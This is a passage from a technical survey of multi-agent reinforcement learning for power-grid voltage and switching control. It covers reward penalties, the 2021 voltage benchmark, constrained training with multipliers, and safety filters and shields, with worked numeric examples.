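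The first term measures voltage deviations across the network, and the second discourages large gains, with weights $\lambda_i$ set by the designer. Computing how $J$ changes with one gain would normally require the matrix $X$ and every bus's voltage. Dong and Cui proved that

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial k_i}=-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\Delta v_i(s)\,\Delta v_i(2t-1-s)+\lambda_i k_i$$

The formula uses only bus $i$'s own gain and voltage record, with the record spanning a period twice as long as the one the cost covers.

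1. With $K$ the diagonal matrix of gains, the deviations follow $\Delta v(t+1)=A\,\Delta v(t)$, where $A=I-XK$.
2. A slightly higher $k_i$ makes inverter $i$ absorb a little more at each step $s$, in proportion to $\Delta v_i(s)$. That extra amount spreads through the feeder by way of $X$ and then evolves under $A$ until step $t$.
3. The effect of bus $i$'s reactive power on bus $j$'s voltage equals the effect of $j$'s on $i$'s, so $X$ is symmetric. It follows that $A^\top X^{-1}=X^{-1}A$. This identity makes it possible to apply the remaining $t-1-s$ steps to the measured voltages instead of to the extra amount, and the $X^{-1}$ in the cost then cancels $X$.
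4. What remains is bus $i$'s own voltage $t-1-s$ steps after step $t$, which is $\Delta v_i(2t-1-s)$.

With $T=1$ and no penalty on the gains, the gradient is $-2\,\Delta v_i(0)\,\Delta v_i(1)$. The gain should rise if the voltage error keeps its sign from one step to the next, because the correction was too weak, and fall if the error changes sign, because the correction overshot. In the earlier example with two inverters and a gain of 4, the error went from 0.02 to −0.036, so the gradient is +0.00144 and both inverters lower their gains.

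The agents can learn at the same time here because their separate updates add up to one gradient step on a single cost. This avoids the moving-target problem and solves credit assignment without a critic. But the feeder must follow the linear model, and while the buses record, active power must stay constant and every bus must hold its gains fixed. The gains must also stay within bounds that keep the group stable, and setting those bounds requires rough knowledge of $X$. The cancellation needs $X^{-1}$ in the cost, so it would not work for a plain sum of squared voltage errors. When solar output and demand keep changing, the proof guarantees bounded voltage deviations but no longer an exact gradient.

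Dong and Cui tested the method on a simulated 33-bus feeder, using the nonlinear equations and one-minute steps. The load and solar data came from a real distribution system in California.

| Average over 30 days | Fixed gains | Gains updated from local records |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cost | 1.035 | 0.614 |
| Time outside 0.95–1.05 p.u. per day | 20.8 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

On the day shown in detail, load rose sharply after 15:00 and the inverters raised their gains in response. The average voltage deviation that day was 31% lower than with fixed gains, but the inverters used 8% more reactive power. The study compares the method with only one set of fixed gains, so part of the improvement may come from those gains being too low for such afternoons. The study also does not test the effect of meter noise, which would affect every product of two readings in the formula.

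### Dividing up the credit

Other methods change how training credits each agent. Value decomposition learns a separate value for each agent and combines these into an estimate of the team's value. QMIX, a well-known version, requires the team's value to rise whenever any agent's own value rises. The two-inverter game violates this requirement, because absorbing is better for inverter 1 if inverter 2 does nothing and worse if inverter 2 absorbs. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a QMIX variant did poorly at every size from 6 to 114 agents, and they suspect this requirement is the reason.

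The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits an agent with its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. Suppose both inverters in the game absorb. The first to join raises the reward from −6 to 0, a contribution of +6, and the second lowers it from 0 to −10. Each inverter is first in one of the two orders, so each gets $(6-10)/2=-2$. The two credits add up to the total change of −4. If only inverter 1 absorbs, it gets +6 and the idle inverter gets 0.

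Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the Shapley value to decisions over time and tests two resulting algorithms on voltage control. The credits add up to the total, treat equal agents equally, reflect contributions and identify agents that contribute nothing. Training, however, must estimate what groups that never formed would have achieved. Ten agents have 1,024 possible groups and 30 have over a billion, so in practice the algorithms sample them. The theory also builds on convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. But when inverters correct an overvoltage, the first one often helps most.

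### Messages in operation

Agents can also coordinate during operation. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) trained storage agents independently, then added a coordination step because the agents' combined response can be too strong and break the voltage limits.

In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), simulated buildings share a cap on the power they draw. Each agent trains alone, with an extra input that works like a price on grid power. In operation, an agent raises its price when its building uses more than an equal share of the cap and lowers it when the building uses less, then moves the price towards its neighbours' average.

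The experiment covered seven buildings, two of them with double demand, under a cap of 27% of peak demand. When the agents exchanged messages, they settled on a common price, every building got its energy, and the cost was within 0.1% of a central coordinator's. Without messages, the total stayed under the cap only because the agents kept postponing demand. The two high-demand buildings' prices rose to the maximum because an equal share could never cover their needs. The method runs with 1,000 agents and took 27 minutes to train. It assumes that no agent's action changes another's state, which rules out voltage control. Its cap applies to the long-run average, so a transformer could still overload for an hour.

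| Remedy | What training needs | What operation needs | If messages fail in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared critic | Every agent's observations and actions | Own observations | No effect |
| Critic with nearby data | Neighbours' observations and actions | Own observations | No effect |
| Value decomposition | Every agent's data, and a team value that rises with each agent's own | Own observations | No effect |
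| Shapley credit | Every agent's data, and estimates for groups that never acted | Own observations | No effect |
| Local gradient (Dong and Cui) | Own voltage record and safe bounds on the gains | The same, since learning continues | No effect |
| Shared price (Amaya-Corredor and colleagues) | A simulated building and a range of prices | Neighbours' prices | Demand piles up if no messages arrive |

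Sending everything to one central learner also makes training depend on the communication network. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) simulated links that failed 90% of the time, and the central learner became a single point of failure and learned more slowly.

Most tests of partial message loss in operation come from other fields, and their results differ. *HALight* (2026) trained traffic-light agents with perfect communication, then dropped up to half of their messages or delayed them by up to five steps. Average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), replacing 20% or 50% of the messages with random noise lowered success rates for teams of 48 or more. The results may differ partly because *HALight* replaced lost messages with zeros, which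 an agent can ignore, while noise looks like real information. Agents can also learn to predict missing messages, and *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) reports that this helped most when fewer than 40% of messages got through.

These results may not carry over to power grids. A traffic light that acts on old data makes some drivers wait longer, but late data can make frequency control unstable.

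## Putting grid limits into the training objective

Coordination only helps if the agents learn the grid's limits. They cannot learn these from a stability condition built into an inverter's controller, because voltages can settle outside the limits without oscillating. Developers can instead subtract a penalty from the reward when a voltage leaves its limits, using a weight they choose in advance. Alternatively, they can set how much violation they will accept and let the training algorithm adjust the weight until the agents stay within that amount.

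### The shape of a penalty

Wang and colleagues use the reward

$$r = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\ell(v_i)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|q_j|$$

Here $\ell(v_i)$ is the penalty for the voltage at bus $i$, $|V|$ is the number of buses, and $N$ is the number of inverters. The second term, the average reactive power, is a proxy for power losses, and its weight $\alpha$ is 0.1.

A single inverter on the example feeder shows how the choice of $\ell$ affects the best policy. Its voltage is 1.07 p.u., and each unit of reactive power it absorbs lowers the voltage by 0.4 p.u., so it must absorb 0.05 units to reach the limit of 1.05 p.u. If the average covers only this bus, the best policy under each penalty is as follows.

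| Penalty | Final voltage (p.u.) | Reactive power used |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | 1.000 | 0.175 |
| Squared deviation | 1.070 | 0 |
| Ten times the squared deviation | 1.0125 | 0.144 |
| Bowl shape that turns steep at 1.04 | 1.040 | 0.075 |

Under the absolute penalty, each unit of reactive power the agent absorbs lowers the voltage penalty by 0.4 and raises the penalty on reactive power by 0.1. The agent therefore keeps absorbing until the voltage reaches 1.00, which takes three and a half times the reactive power needed to return to the limit. Under the squared penalty, the first unit lowers the voltage penalty by only 2 × 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.056. This is less than 0.1, so the agent leaves the voltage outside the limit. The bowl-shaped penalty, which Wang and colleagues proposed, is nearly flat around the rated voltage and steep outside the limits.

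No penalty shape suits every network, because the reduction in penalty depends on how strongly the inverter moves the voltage. Averaging also affects the balance between the two terms. On a network with 322 buses and 38 inverters, a violation at one bus has a weight of 1/322 in the voltage term, while one inverter's reactive power has a weight of 1/38 in the reactive-power term.

### The 2021 voltage benchmark

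Before 2021, researchers tested learned voltage control on different cases, so nobody could compare their results. Wang and colleagues published a common simulator with three networks, each divided into regions.

| Buses | Regions | Agents | Rated solar output relative to rated demand | Penalty that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | Absolute |
| 141 | 9 | 22 | 4 | Bowl |
| 322 | 22 | 38 | 2.5 | Squared |

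The simulator combines three years of demand from 232 Portuguese consumers with Belgian solar data, in three-minute steps. Each inverter has 20% more capacity than its panels need, which leaves room for some reactive power even in full sun. The main measure is the share of steps in which every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. A step fails if even one bus is slightly out of range, so the measure gets stricter as networks grow.

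Wang and colleagues ran seven algorithms with all three penalties. MADDPG, whose critic takes in every agent's action, and MATD3, a refinement of it, did well on all three networks. COMA and SQDDPG, which estimate each agent's individual contribution, fell behind on the largest. The two versions of PPO did poorly despite their strong record in games. Wang and colleagues suspected that PPO's small policy updates could not keep up with a fast-changing grid.

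The absolute penalty kept voltages in range most often on the two smaller networks, but it also caused the highest losses on the 141-bus network. The squared penalty did worst on the two smaller networks and best on the 322-bus network, perhaps because its gentler slope helps many agents adapt to one another. An algorithm's rank could therefore change with the penalty, although the goal stayed the same.

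The comparison with conventional control is more limited. It follows one hard-to-control bus per network through a summer day and a winter day, with MADDPG as the learned controller. On the 33-bus network, every method kept the voltage in range. Power losses were lower with MADDPG than with droop control and higher than with OPF, although the droop settings may not have been the best available. On the 322-bus network in winter, the agent at the chosen bus pushed reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased the losses and the voltage error. Wang and colleagues think the agents, which used one policy all year, may have settled on behaviour that suited the other seasons. They concluded that learned control did not clearly beat droop control and was sometimes worse.

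### What later agents improved

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer*, changed the neural network but kept the penalties. The original agents received all the measurements from their region as a long list. The new ones treat each bus as a separate item and use the wiring diagram to relate it to its neighbours. During training, they also predict how many buses in their region have a voltage that is out of range. On the largest power network, the new design brought little benefit without this extra task.

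| Network and algorithm | Summer steps in range, before → after | Winter steps in range | Summer power loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 buses, MADDPG | 72.9% → 97.8% | 71.1% → 100% | 0.91 → 1.10 |
| 141 buses, MATD3 | 73.4% → 97.4% | 89.9% → 100% | 1.08 → 1.06 |
| 322 buses, MADDPG | 75.0% → 86.3% | 97.8% → 98.0% | 0.040 → 0.044 |
| 322 buses, MATD3 | 54.1% → 89.5% | 89.4% → 99.3% | 0.040 → 0.046 |

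The results also depended less on the penalty shape, but even the best summer result on 322 buses leaves at least one bus out of range for about two and a half hours a day. The first row shows another weakness of the reward. The agents more than halved their reactive power, which the reward encouraged, but real losses rose by a fifth. Reactive power is easy to measure at each inverter but is a poor proxy for losses across the network.

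The benchmark is still in use. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) calls it common, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes all three of its networks. Papers that use it do not all have the same goal. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) mainly aims to reduce losses on the 141-bus network and to keep voltage in range more of the time on the 322-bus network.

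### Letting training set the weight

The second approach keeps the limit out of the reward. Let $C_t$ be a violation cost, for example 1 if any bus is out of range at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The agents then solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le c$$

where $c$ is the violation budget. Writing $J_r$ and $J_C$ for the two expected sums, the algorithm combines them into one function,

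$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-c\bigr)$$

and alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$, then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi)-c)\bigr\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier sets the penalty for violations. It rises while the agents exceed the budget and falls while they are under it. With a tight budget it rises much faster than it falls. If the budget is 0.1% of steps and the agents violate the limit in 5%, each update adds $0.049\eta$. Once the violations stop, each update subtracts only $0.001\eta$, so the agents may stay overcautious for a long time.

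Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, applied this approach to the 2021 benchmark. Two critics guide the policies, one estimating future reward and the other future violations. A third network estimates violations at the current step only, and this estimate is used to adjust the multiplier. They used a separate network because estimates of future violations tend to be too low, which reduces the multiplier too early. When they used the future-violation critic both to guide the policies and to adjust the multiplier, the share of time that voltages stayed in range rose to a high level and then fell.

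| Approximate share of steps with all buses in range | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG with a fixed penalty | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Earlier method that corrects unsafe actions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qu, Ma and Wu | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The figures in the middle row come from that method's own paper. The table omits the transformer agents of Wang, Feng and colleagues, which had already come close to 1.0 on 141 buses. On 322 buses the results varied widely between training runs, and Qu, Ma and Wu think it may be impossible for any policy to keep every bus in range there.

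The definition of the violation cost also mattered. A cost of 0 or 1 worked on 33 buses but failed on the larger networks. When some bus is out of range at nearly every step, the cost is nearly always 1, so the agents cannot distinguish a slightly bad action from a terrible one. A cost of 0.5 whenever at least 90% of buses were in range worked best overall.

The cost limit was loose. Qu, Ma and Wu rescale the cost to run from −1 to 1 and set the limit at −0.5. If the rescaling is linear, agents could meet this limit with up to 10% of buses out of range in half of all steps. The agents did much better than that, so the limit alone does not explain the result.

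### Multipliers on other grids, and with more agents

Results elsewhere are less encouraging. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested multipliers on several simulated grid tasks. In one, a single agent decides which of 54 generators run on a 118-bus transmission grid. A plain PPO agent, whose reward counted only operating cost, spent £1.58 million a day and overloaded a line in 36% of steps. With multipliers, overloads fell to 6% of steps and shortfalls in reserve capacity disappeared, but the daily cost rose to £3.50 million. Part of that increase is the cost of providing reserves and respecting line limits, which the plain agent ignored. The target was zero overloads, and no controller met it. Even keeping all 54 generators on left overloads in about 3% of steps.

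On a 33-bus distribution network, a plain PPO agent controlling six flexible loads left 0.0003 buses out of range per step, while the constrained agent, trained with the multiplier, left 0.017 and saved about half as much energy. Pan and colleagues explain that violations became so rare during training that there was almost no signal for updating the multiplier. The zero budget probably contributed, because it means the multiplier can rise but never fall under the update rule above.

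Their test with twelve agents (batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus network) gave a similar result. There were almost no violations in the normal voltage range, so the researchers narrowed the range for one test. Voltages were then out of range in 4.9 of the day's 48 steps with fixed-penalty agents, 6.0 with droop control, 7.9 with constrained agents and 8.7 with no control. Doubling the fixed penalty changed nothing. This is weak evidence of how multipliers behave when limits are tight, because the constrained agents had trained in conditions where violations were rare. Constrained agents also did badly on the simulated transmission grids of Marchesini and colleagues.

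Fixed weights can fail just as easily. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues simulated buildings that share a cap on grid power. They trained agents with 414 pairs of fixed weights, one for the cap and one for unmet demand, and only 7 pairs kept consumption under the cap without postponing demand forever. Their shared-price method avoids this search for weights because the agents adjust the price during operation. When neighbours exchanged messages, the method worked at caps of 30% and 40% of peak demand, but unmet demand kept growing at a cap of 20%.

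That method can run with 1,000 agents because no building affects another's state. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list earlier constrained methods without this restriction, whose largest tests had 5 to 20 agents. Such methods may scale further than the list suggests, since Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023) report tests with 500 agents in *DeCOM*.

### What an average limit permits

A year has 175,200 three-minute steps, so a budget of one violation per 1,000 steps allows about 175 violations, or almost nine hours. These could all occur on the same street during evening peaks, for instance for half an hour on each of the 17 coldest evenings. The 0-or-1 cost also treats a voltage of 1.051 p.u. the same as one of 1.20 p.u.

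| Limit | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 0.1% of steps in violation | About 175 violations a year, at any time |
| Probability at each step | At most a 0.1% chance at every time of day | One day in 1,000 with violations from morning to night |
| Probability over a day | At most a 1% chance of any violation | Three or four bad days a year, however severe |
| Worst case | No violation for any weather and demand in a stated set | Violations in conditions outside the set |

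Which of these is good enough depends on the equipment. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that averages suit shared resources where a brief spike does no harm. A transformer that heats slowly can fit that description if the spikes are spread out. Load shedding does not, because relays start disconnecting customers the first time the frequency reaches the threshold. Some researchers have trained agents with a cap on the probability of a violation or with a limit on each step, but all the multiplier methods described above use averages.

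Sampling cannot establish a worst-case limit. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a run of 3,000 independent steps has a 5% chance of containing no violations. Consecutive steps on a grid are far from independent, since the same cloudless afternoon affects all of them. A convincing test therefore needs many more steps.

### Why training has to happen off the grid

The multiplier responds to violations, so the agents have to break the limit before they learn the penalty for breaking it. In the standard algorithm the multiplier starts at zero, so the first policies ignore the limit. Qu, Ma and Wu also add random noise to every action during training so that the agents discover alternatives. On a live feeder, the effects of all these trial actions would reach customers' appliances.

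The amount of training needed is an equally serious obstacle to learning on a live grid. Pan and colleagues trained twelve agents for 10 million half-hour steps, or about 570 years of operation. Their simulator runs entirely on a graphics processor and completes this in 79 seconds, compared with about 17 hours for conventional versions. Dong and Cui's inverters could learn in service, however, because every gain they may try lies within bounds that keep the feeder stable.

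### Limits that independent agents cannot learn to share

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with one agent, finding the right multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that this equivalence can fail when several agents choose their actions independently.

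The game with two inverters and one overvoltage shows why. The reward is 0 if exactly one inverter absorbs reactive power, −6 if neither does and −10 if both do. Now add a limit on wear, so that each inverter may absorb in at most half of all steps. A central controller can toss a coin at each step and pick one inverter, which earns the full reward and meets both limits. Inverters that toss separate coins cannot do this. If they absorb with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the average reward is

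$$-6(1-p)(1-q)-10pq$$

and the best they can do within the limits is −3, with one inverter absorbing half the time and the other never.

Multiplier training does not find even that. When both multipliers are low, the best response is for one inverter to absorb all the time. This breaks its limit, so its multiplier rises until the other inverter takes over and breaks its own limit, and the two keep swapping roles. Averaged over training, each inverter absorbs about half the time, but an operator has to install a single policy, and every policy along the way breaks a limit.

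Chen and colleagues construct an example in which the same thing happens and the multiplier method never produces a policy that meets the limits. In general, they can prove only that the violation shrinks to a level set by the duality gap, which is the difference between the value the multiplier calculation predicts (0 in the inverter game) and the value independent agents can achieve (−3). According to *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), the gap persists when the agents' policies are restricted to a limited class, such as neural networks of a fixed size.

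The best policies are also hard to compute. Chen and colleagues show that requiring the agents to act independently adds quadratic equations to the problem, which then has no known polynomial-time algorithm. This difficulty has a different source from the one Bernstein and colleagues proved, because here every agent observes the whole state. Without the limits, or with a single agent, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

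Chen and colleagues also tried a method without multipliers. At each update, it checks whether the agents are breaking any limits. If they are, it tries to reduce one of the violations, and otherwise it improves the reward. This method solves the example on which the multiplier method fails. In another example, it never meets the limit, whereas the multiplier method finds the best policy in one iteration.

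A shared random number would close the gap in the inverter game because both inverters could base their choices on it. A clock would also work, with one inverter absorbing in odd steps and the other in even steps. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the basis of the multiplier method holds in a cooperative setting, but its proof requires that any random mixture of two permitted joint policies is itself permitted. The buildings of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues avoid the problem because, unlike in voltage control, each building's bill and consumption depend only on its own actions, so coordinating random choices with a neighbour would gain nothing.

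### Why the rankings disagree

MADDPG was among the best algorithms on the 2021 voltage benchmark, and multi-agent PPO was among the worst. In the buildings test, multi-agent PPO did better, staying close to the cap while MADDPG exceeded it. Multi-agent PPO also did best in the switching tests on 14 substations. PPO's cautious updates therefore don't always hurt its performance on power grids.

The tests differ in their action types, scoring and tuning. Inverter agents choose continuous values, which suits MADDPG, while switching agents choose from a list. One benchmark scores time in range, another survival and a third average consumption. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues chose the fixed weights for all their baselines from a search that used independent PPO agents, which may have favoured PPO.

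Two studies can use the same network but set different problems. Pan and colleagues use a 141-bus network, as Wang and colleagues do, and find that independent PPO beats droop control on it. But in Pan's version, no voltage rises above the substation's, even with twice the solar capacity, so the agents never face the midday overvoltage that dominates the 2021 benchmark.

The ranking of two controllers can change between test settings even when neither one learns. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compares two rule-based switching controllers. On a 5-bus grid with simulated attacks, the first survived the whole test and the second survived 83% of it. On a 14-bus grid without attacks, the second survived 96% and the first 85%. In a harder setting they survived 7.4% and 7.7%, too close to rank them.

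## Checking actions before they reach the grid

Penalties and multipliers make dangerous actions rarer, but a trained agent can still propose one. A safety filter between the policy and the equipment predicts what each proposed action would do to the grid and lets the action through if every limit holds. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest permitted action. The filter works at every step, whatever the agent has learned, but it needs a model of the grid while it runs.

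### The nearest permitted action

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, wrote the substitution for solar inverters as a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{q}\ \tfrac12\lVert q-\pi(s)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline{v}\le v_0+Rp+Xq\le\overline{v}$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the reactive power that the policy proposes in state $s$, and $q$ is the reactive power that the inverters produce. The middle expression is the linear feeder model, where $v_0$ is the substation voltage, and the limits $\underline{v}$ and $\overline{v}$ are 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. If the proposal already respects the limits, the solution is $q = \pi(s)$.

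Suppose a single inverter's policy proposes no reactive power, and the filter predicts a voltage of 1.07 p.u., above the limit of 1.05. Each unit of reactive power changes the voltage by 0.1 p.u., so the filter makes the inverter absorb 0.2 units. Absorbing 0.3 units would also be safe, but the filter picks the safe action closest to the proposal.

Chen, Shi and colleagues added this filter to a trained agent on a simulated 13-bus feeder, with new settings every six seconds. The filter used the linear model, while the simulation used the full power-flow equations. Voltages were out of range in 10.82% of cases with the agent alone, 9.96% with a linear rule and 0.01% with the filter. The filtered agent used about 19% more reactive power than the unfiltered one, and each decision took 19 milliseconds instead of 9.

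The correction can fall short if the filter's estimate of the sensitivity is wrong. If a unit of reactive power moves the voltage by 0.07 instead of the estimated 0.1, absorbing 0.2 units lowers the voltage from 1.07 to 1.056, which is still above the 1.05 limit. A safety margin can cover this error. If the filter's target is 1.041 instead of 1.05, the inverter absorbs 0.29 units and the true voltage ends just below 1.05. But when the original estimate is right, the inverter absorbs 45% more than it needs to.

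### Barrier functions, in operation and in training

A filter that only compares the next voltage with the limit may do nothing until the limit is one step away. A barrier function makes it act earlier. Let $h$ be the distance between the current state and the limit. The filter permits only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -a\,h$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. The closer the grid is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With a frequency limit 0.07 hertz below nominal and $a=2$ per second, a frequency 0.04 hertz above the limit may fall by at most 0.08 hertz per second. At 0.01 hertz above the limit, it may fall by at most 0.02. If the condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative.

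The term "barrier function" also describes a penalty used in training. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used one for emergency load shedding, in which operators disconnect some customers so that the voltage can recover after a short circuit. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) introduced the method, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a multiplier method.

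Their recovery standard requires every voltage to reach 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds of the end of the fault, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. One agent observes the voltages at four buses and can disconnect up to 20% of the load at each of three buses per step. The reward subtracts a term that grows without bound as a voltage approaches the limit in force at that moment:

$$B=\sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i-V_{\text{limit}})^2}$$

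The agent's training covered nine fault scenarios in the simulated New England system. After a short circuit of 0.15 seconds at one bus, the agent without safety terms left three buses below 0.9 p.u. at the half-second mark. With either the barrier term or the multiplier, all four observed voltages recovered in time. Both versions also handled a fault at a bus that had no faults in training. The evidence is voltage curves for a few faults, so it doesn't include a violation rate.

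The barrier term $B$ does not guarantee that voltages stay within the limits. Vu and colleagues argue that voltages will almost surely never cross them, because the reward would otherwise become infinitely bad, but a simulation that advances in steps can jump across. $B$ penalises voltages near the limit on either side, so the penalty shrinks as the voltage falls further below it. With a limit of 0.9, $B$ is 400 at a voltage of 0.95, 400 at 0.85, and only 25 at 0.70. The rest of the reward therefore has to discourage low voltages. Su and colleagues class barrier terms in the reward, like multipliers, as soft constraints, which encourage an agent to respect a limit without ensuring that it does.

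### Shields for switches, and droop as a fallback

The optimisation above works for reactive power, which varies continuously. For discrete actions such as switching, researchers use a shield, which blocks any action that would break a limit and substitutes another from a list. The designers can compute the permitted actions in advance, or the shield can simulate each proposed action before the grid carries it out.

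*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, from April 2026, tests a shield in simulation. A single learned policy chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. The shield simulates the next step and replaces the action with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its thermal limit. The controllers trained on the grid with 14 substations and then faced forced line outages there. They also ran on a larger grid without retraining. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours of grid time.

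| Controller | Steps survived after an outage, small grid | Peak line loading | Blocked actions | Peak line loading, larger grid | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learning | 50 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Plain learning with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | – | – |
| Safety rules alone | – | – | – | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy without shield | – | – | – | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

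Under normal conditions on the small grid, plain learning survived 164 steps without the shield, which blocks bad actions, and 188 steps with it. Random actions with the shield survived only 102 steps, so the shield was not a substitute for a learned policy.

After an outage, the shield more than tripled the survival time of the plain policy, but lines still reached 114% of their limit, probably because doing nothing cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded. The full system kept every line within its limit on average, but its shield intervened only once in four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. The outage test did not include the hierarchy without a shield, which would have shown how much the shield contributed.

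On the larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, and peak loading was almost the same under the full system as under plain learning. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that plain learning is insufficient. The paper also describes the "safety rules alone" controller inconsistently and contains a leftover instruction to insert figures, so its numbers deserve some caution.

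A filter also needs a fallback for when its data or model is unavailable. One option is to disconnect the agent and let the equipment run on droop control, with settings that engineers have already checked. Droop control is predictable, which an unfiltered neural network may not be, but it does not ensure that the limits hold. In the single-inverter example, a droop rule that absorbs 2 units of reactive power per 1 p.u. of voltage error would settle at about 1.058 p.u.

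| Safeguard | When it acts | What it needs in operation | What it ensures if its data and model are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or barrier term in the reward | Training only | Nothing | Violations usually become rarer |
| Nearest permitted action | Every step | A prediction of the next state | Limits hold at the next step, if some action allows it |
| Barrier condition | Continuously | The distance to the limit and how fast it is shrinking | The limit holds, if the equipment has enough power |
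| Shield | Every discrete action | A simulator or a precomputed list | Blocked actions never reach the grid |
| Droop fallback | When the filter or agent fails | A local measurement | A known, stable response, but not the limits |

### Ten filters on one feeder

Now suppose ten inverters each change the same voltage by 0.1 p.u. per unit of reactive power, and the predicted voltage is again 1.07 p.u. Each inverter has its own filter, which uses the right sensitivity and correctly calculates that the inverter, acting alone, must absorb 0.2 units. Together the ten inverters absorb 2 units, which lowers the voltage by 0.2 to 0.87 p.u., well below the lower limit of 0.95. At the next step, all ten would overcorrect in the other direction.

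A central filter avoids this by solving one problem for all ten inverters. The nearest joint action is for each to absorb 0.02 units, which brings the voltage to exactly 1.05. But the filter must receive every proposal and enough measurements to predict every voltage before the equipment acts, and a filter failure affects all the agents at once.

Shi, Feng and colleagues built such a filter for the 2021 voltage benchmark in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control* (2023). They first ran the simulated power networks with random actions, then used the results to train a neural network that predicts the voltage at every bus one step later from all the agents' observations and actions. If any predicted voltage is out of range, the filter calculates how a small change in each action would move each voltage. It then solves for the smallest correction that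 would bring the predictions slightly inside the limits, which leaves a margin for prediction errors.

They added the filter to trained MADDPG agents and tested them on ten days from each month.

- On 33 buses, every bus was in range in about 95% of steps in nearly every month, which no unfiltered method achieved.
- On 141 buses, the filter improved results that were already good.
- On 322 buses, unfiltered agents did very badly from May to August. The filter raised the share of steps in range to about 80%, which still leaves some bus out of range for nearly five hours a day.

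Errors in the learned prediction may explain part of that shortfall, and so may a lack of reactive power.

A central filter can also become too slow. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, timed a filter that prevents collisions between every pair of robots in a simulated team. It took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty. The problem is much harder with discrete actions, because ten substation agents with 50 actions each have about $10^{17}$ joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) finds that the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, lists scaling to large systems among the open problems of safe learning.

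The alternative is to divide the limit among the agents in advance, as with the 4-kilowatt cap on each of the ten homes at the end of a feeder. The agents then don't need to exchange messages, but capacity goes unused whenever some of them are idle.

Giving each agent its own shield can also block safe actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that separate shields generally have to exclude some actions that are safe only when combined with certain actions by other agents. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents with separate shields sometimes got stuck because the shields rejected valid moves.

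The inverters could also correct gradually. If each applies a tenth of the correction it calculates and then measures again, ten inverters reach 1.05 p.u. in one step. When only two are running, the excess voltage shrinks by 20% per step, so about a tenth of it remains after ten steps, which take half an hour if each step is three minutes.

### A local filter for frequency

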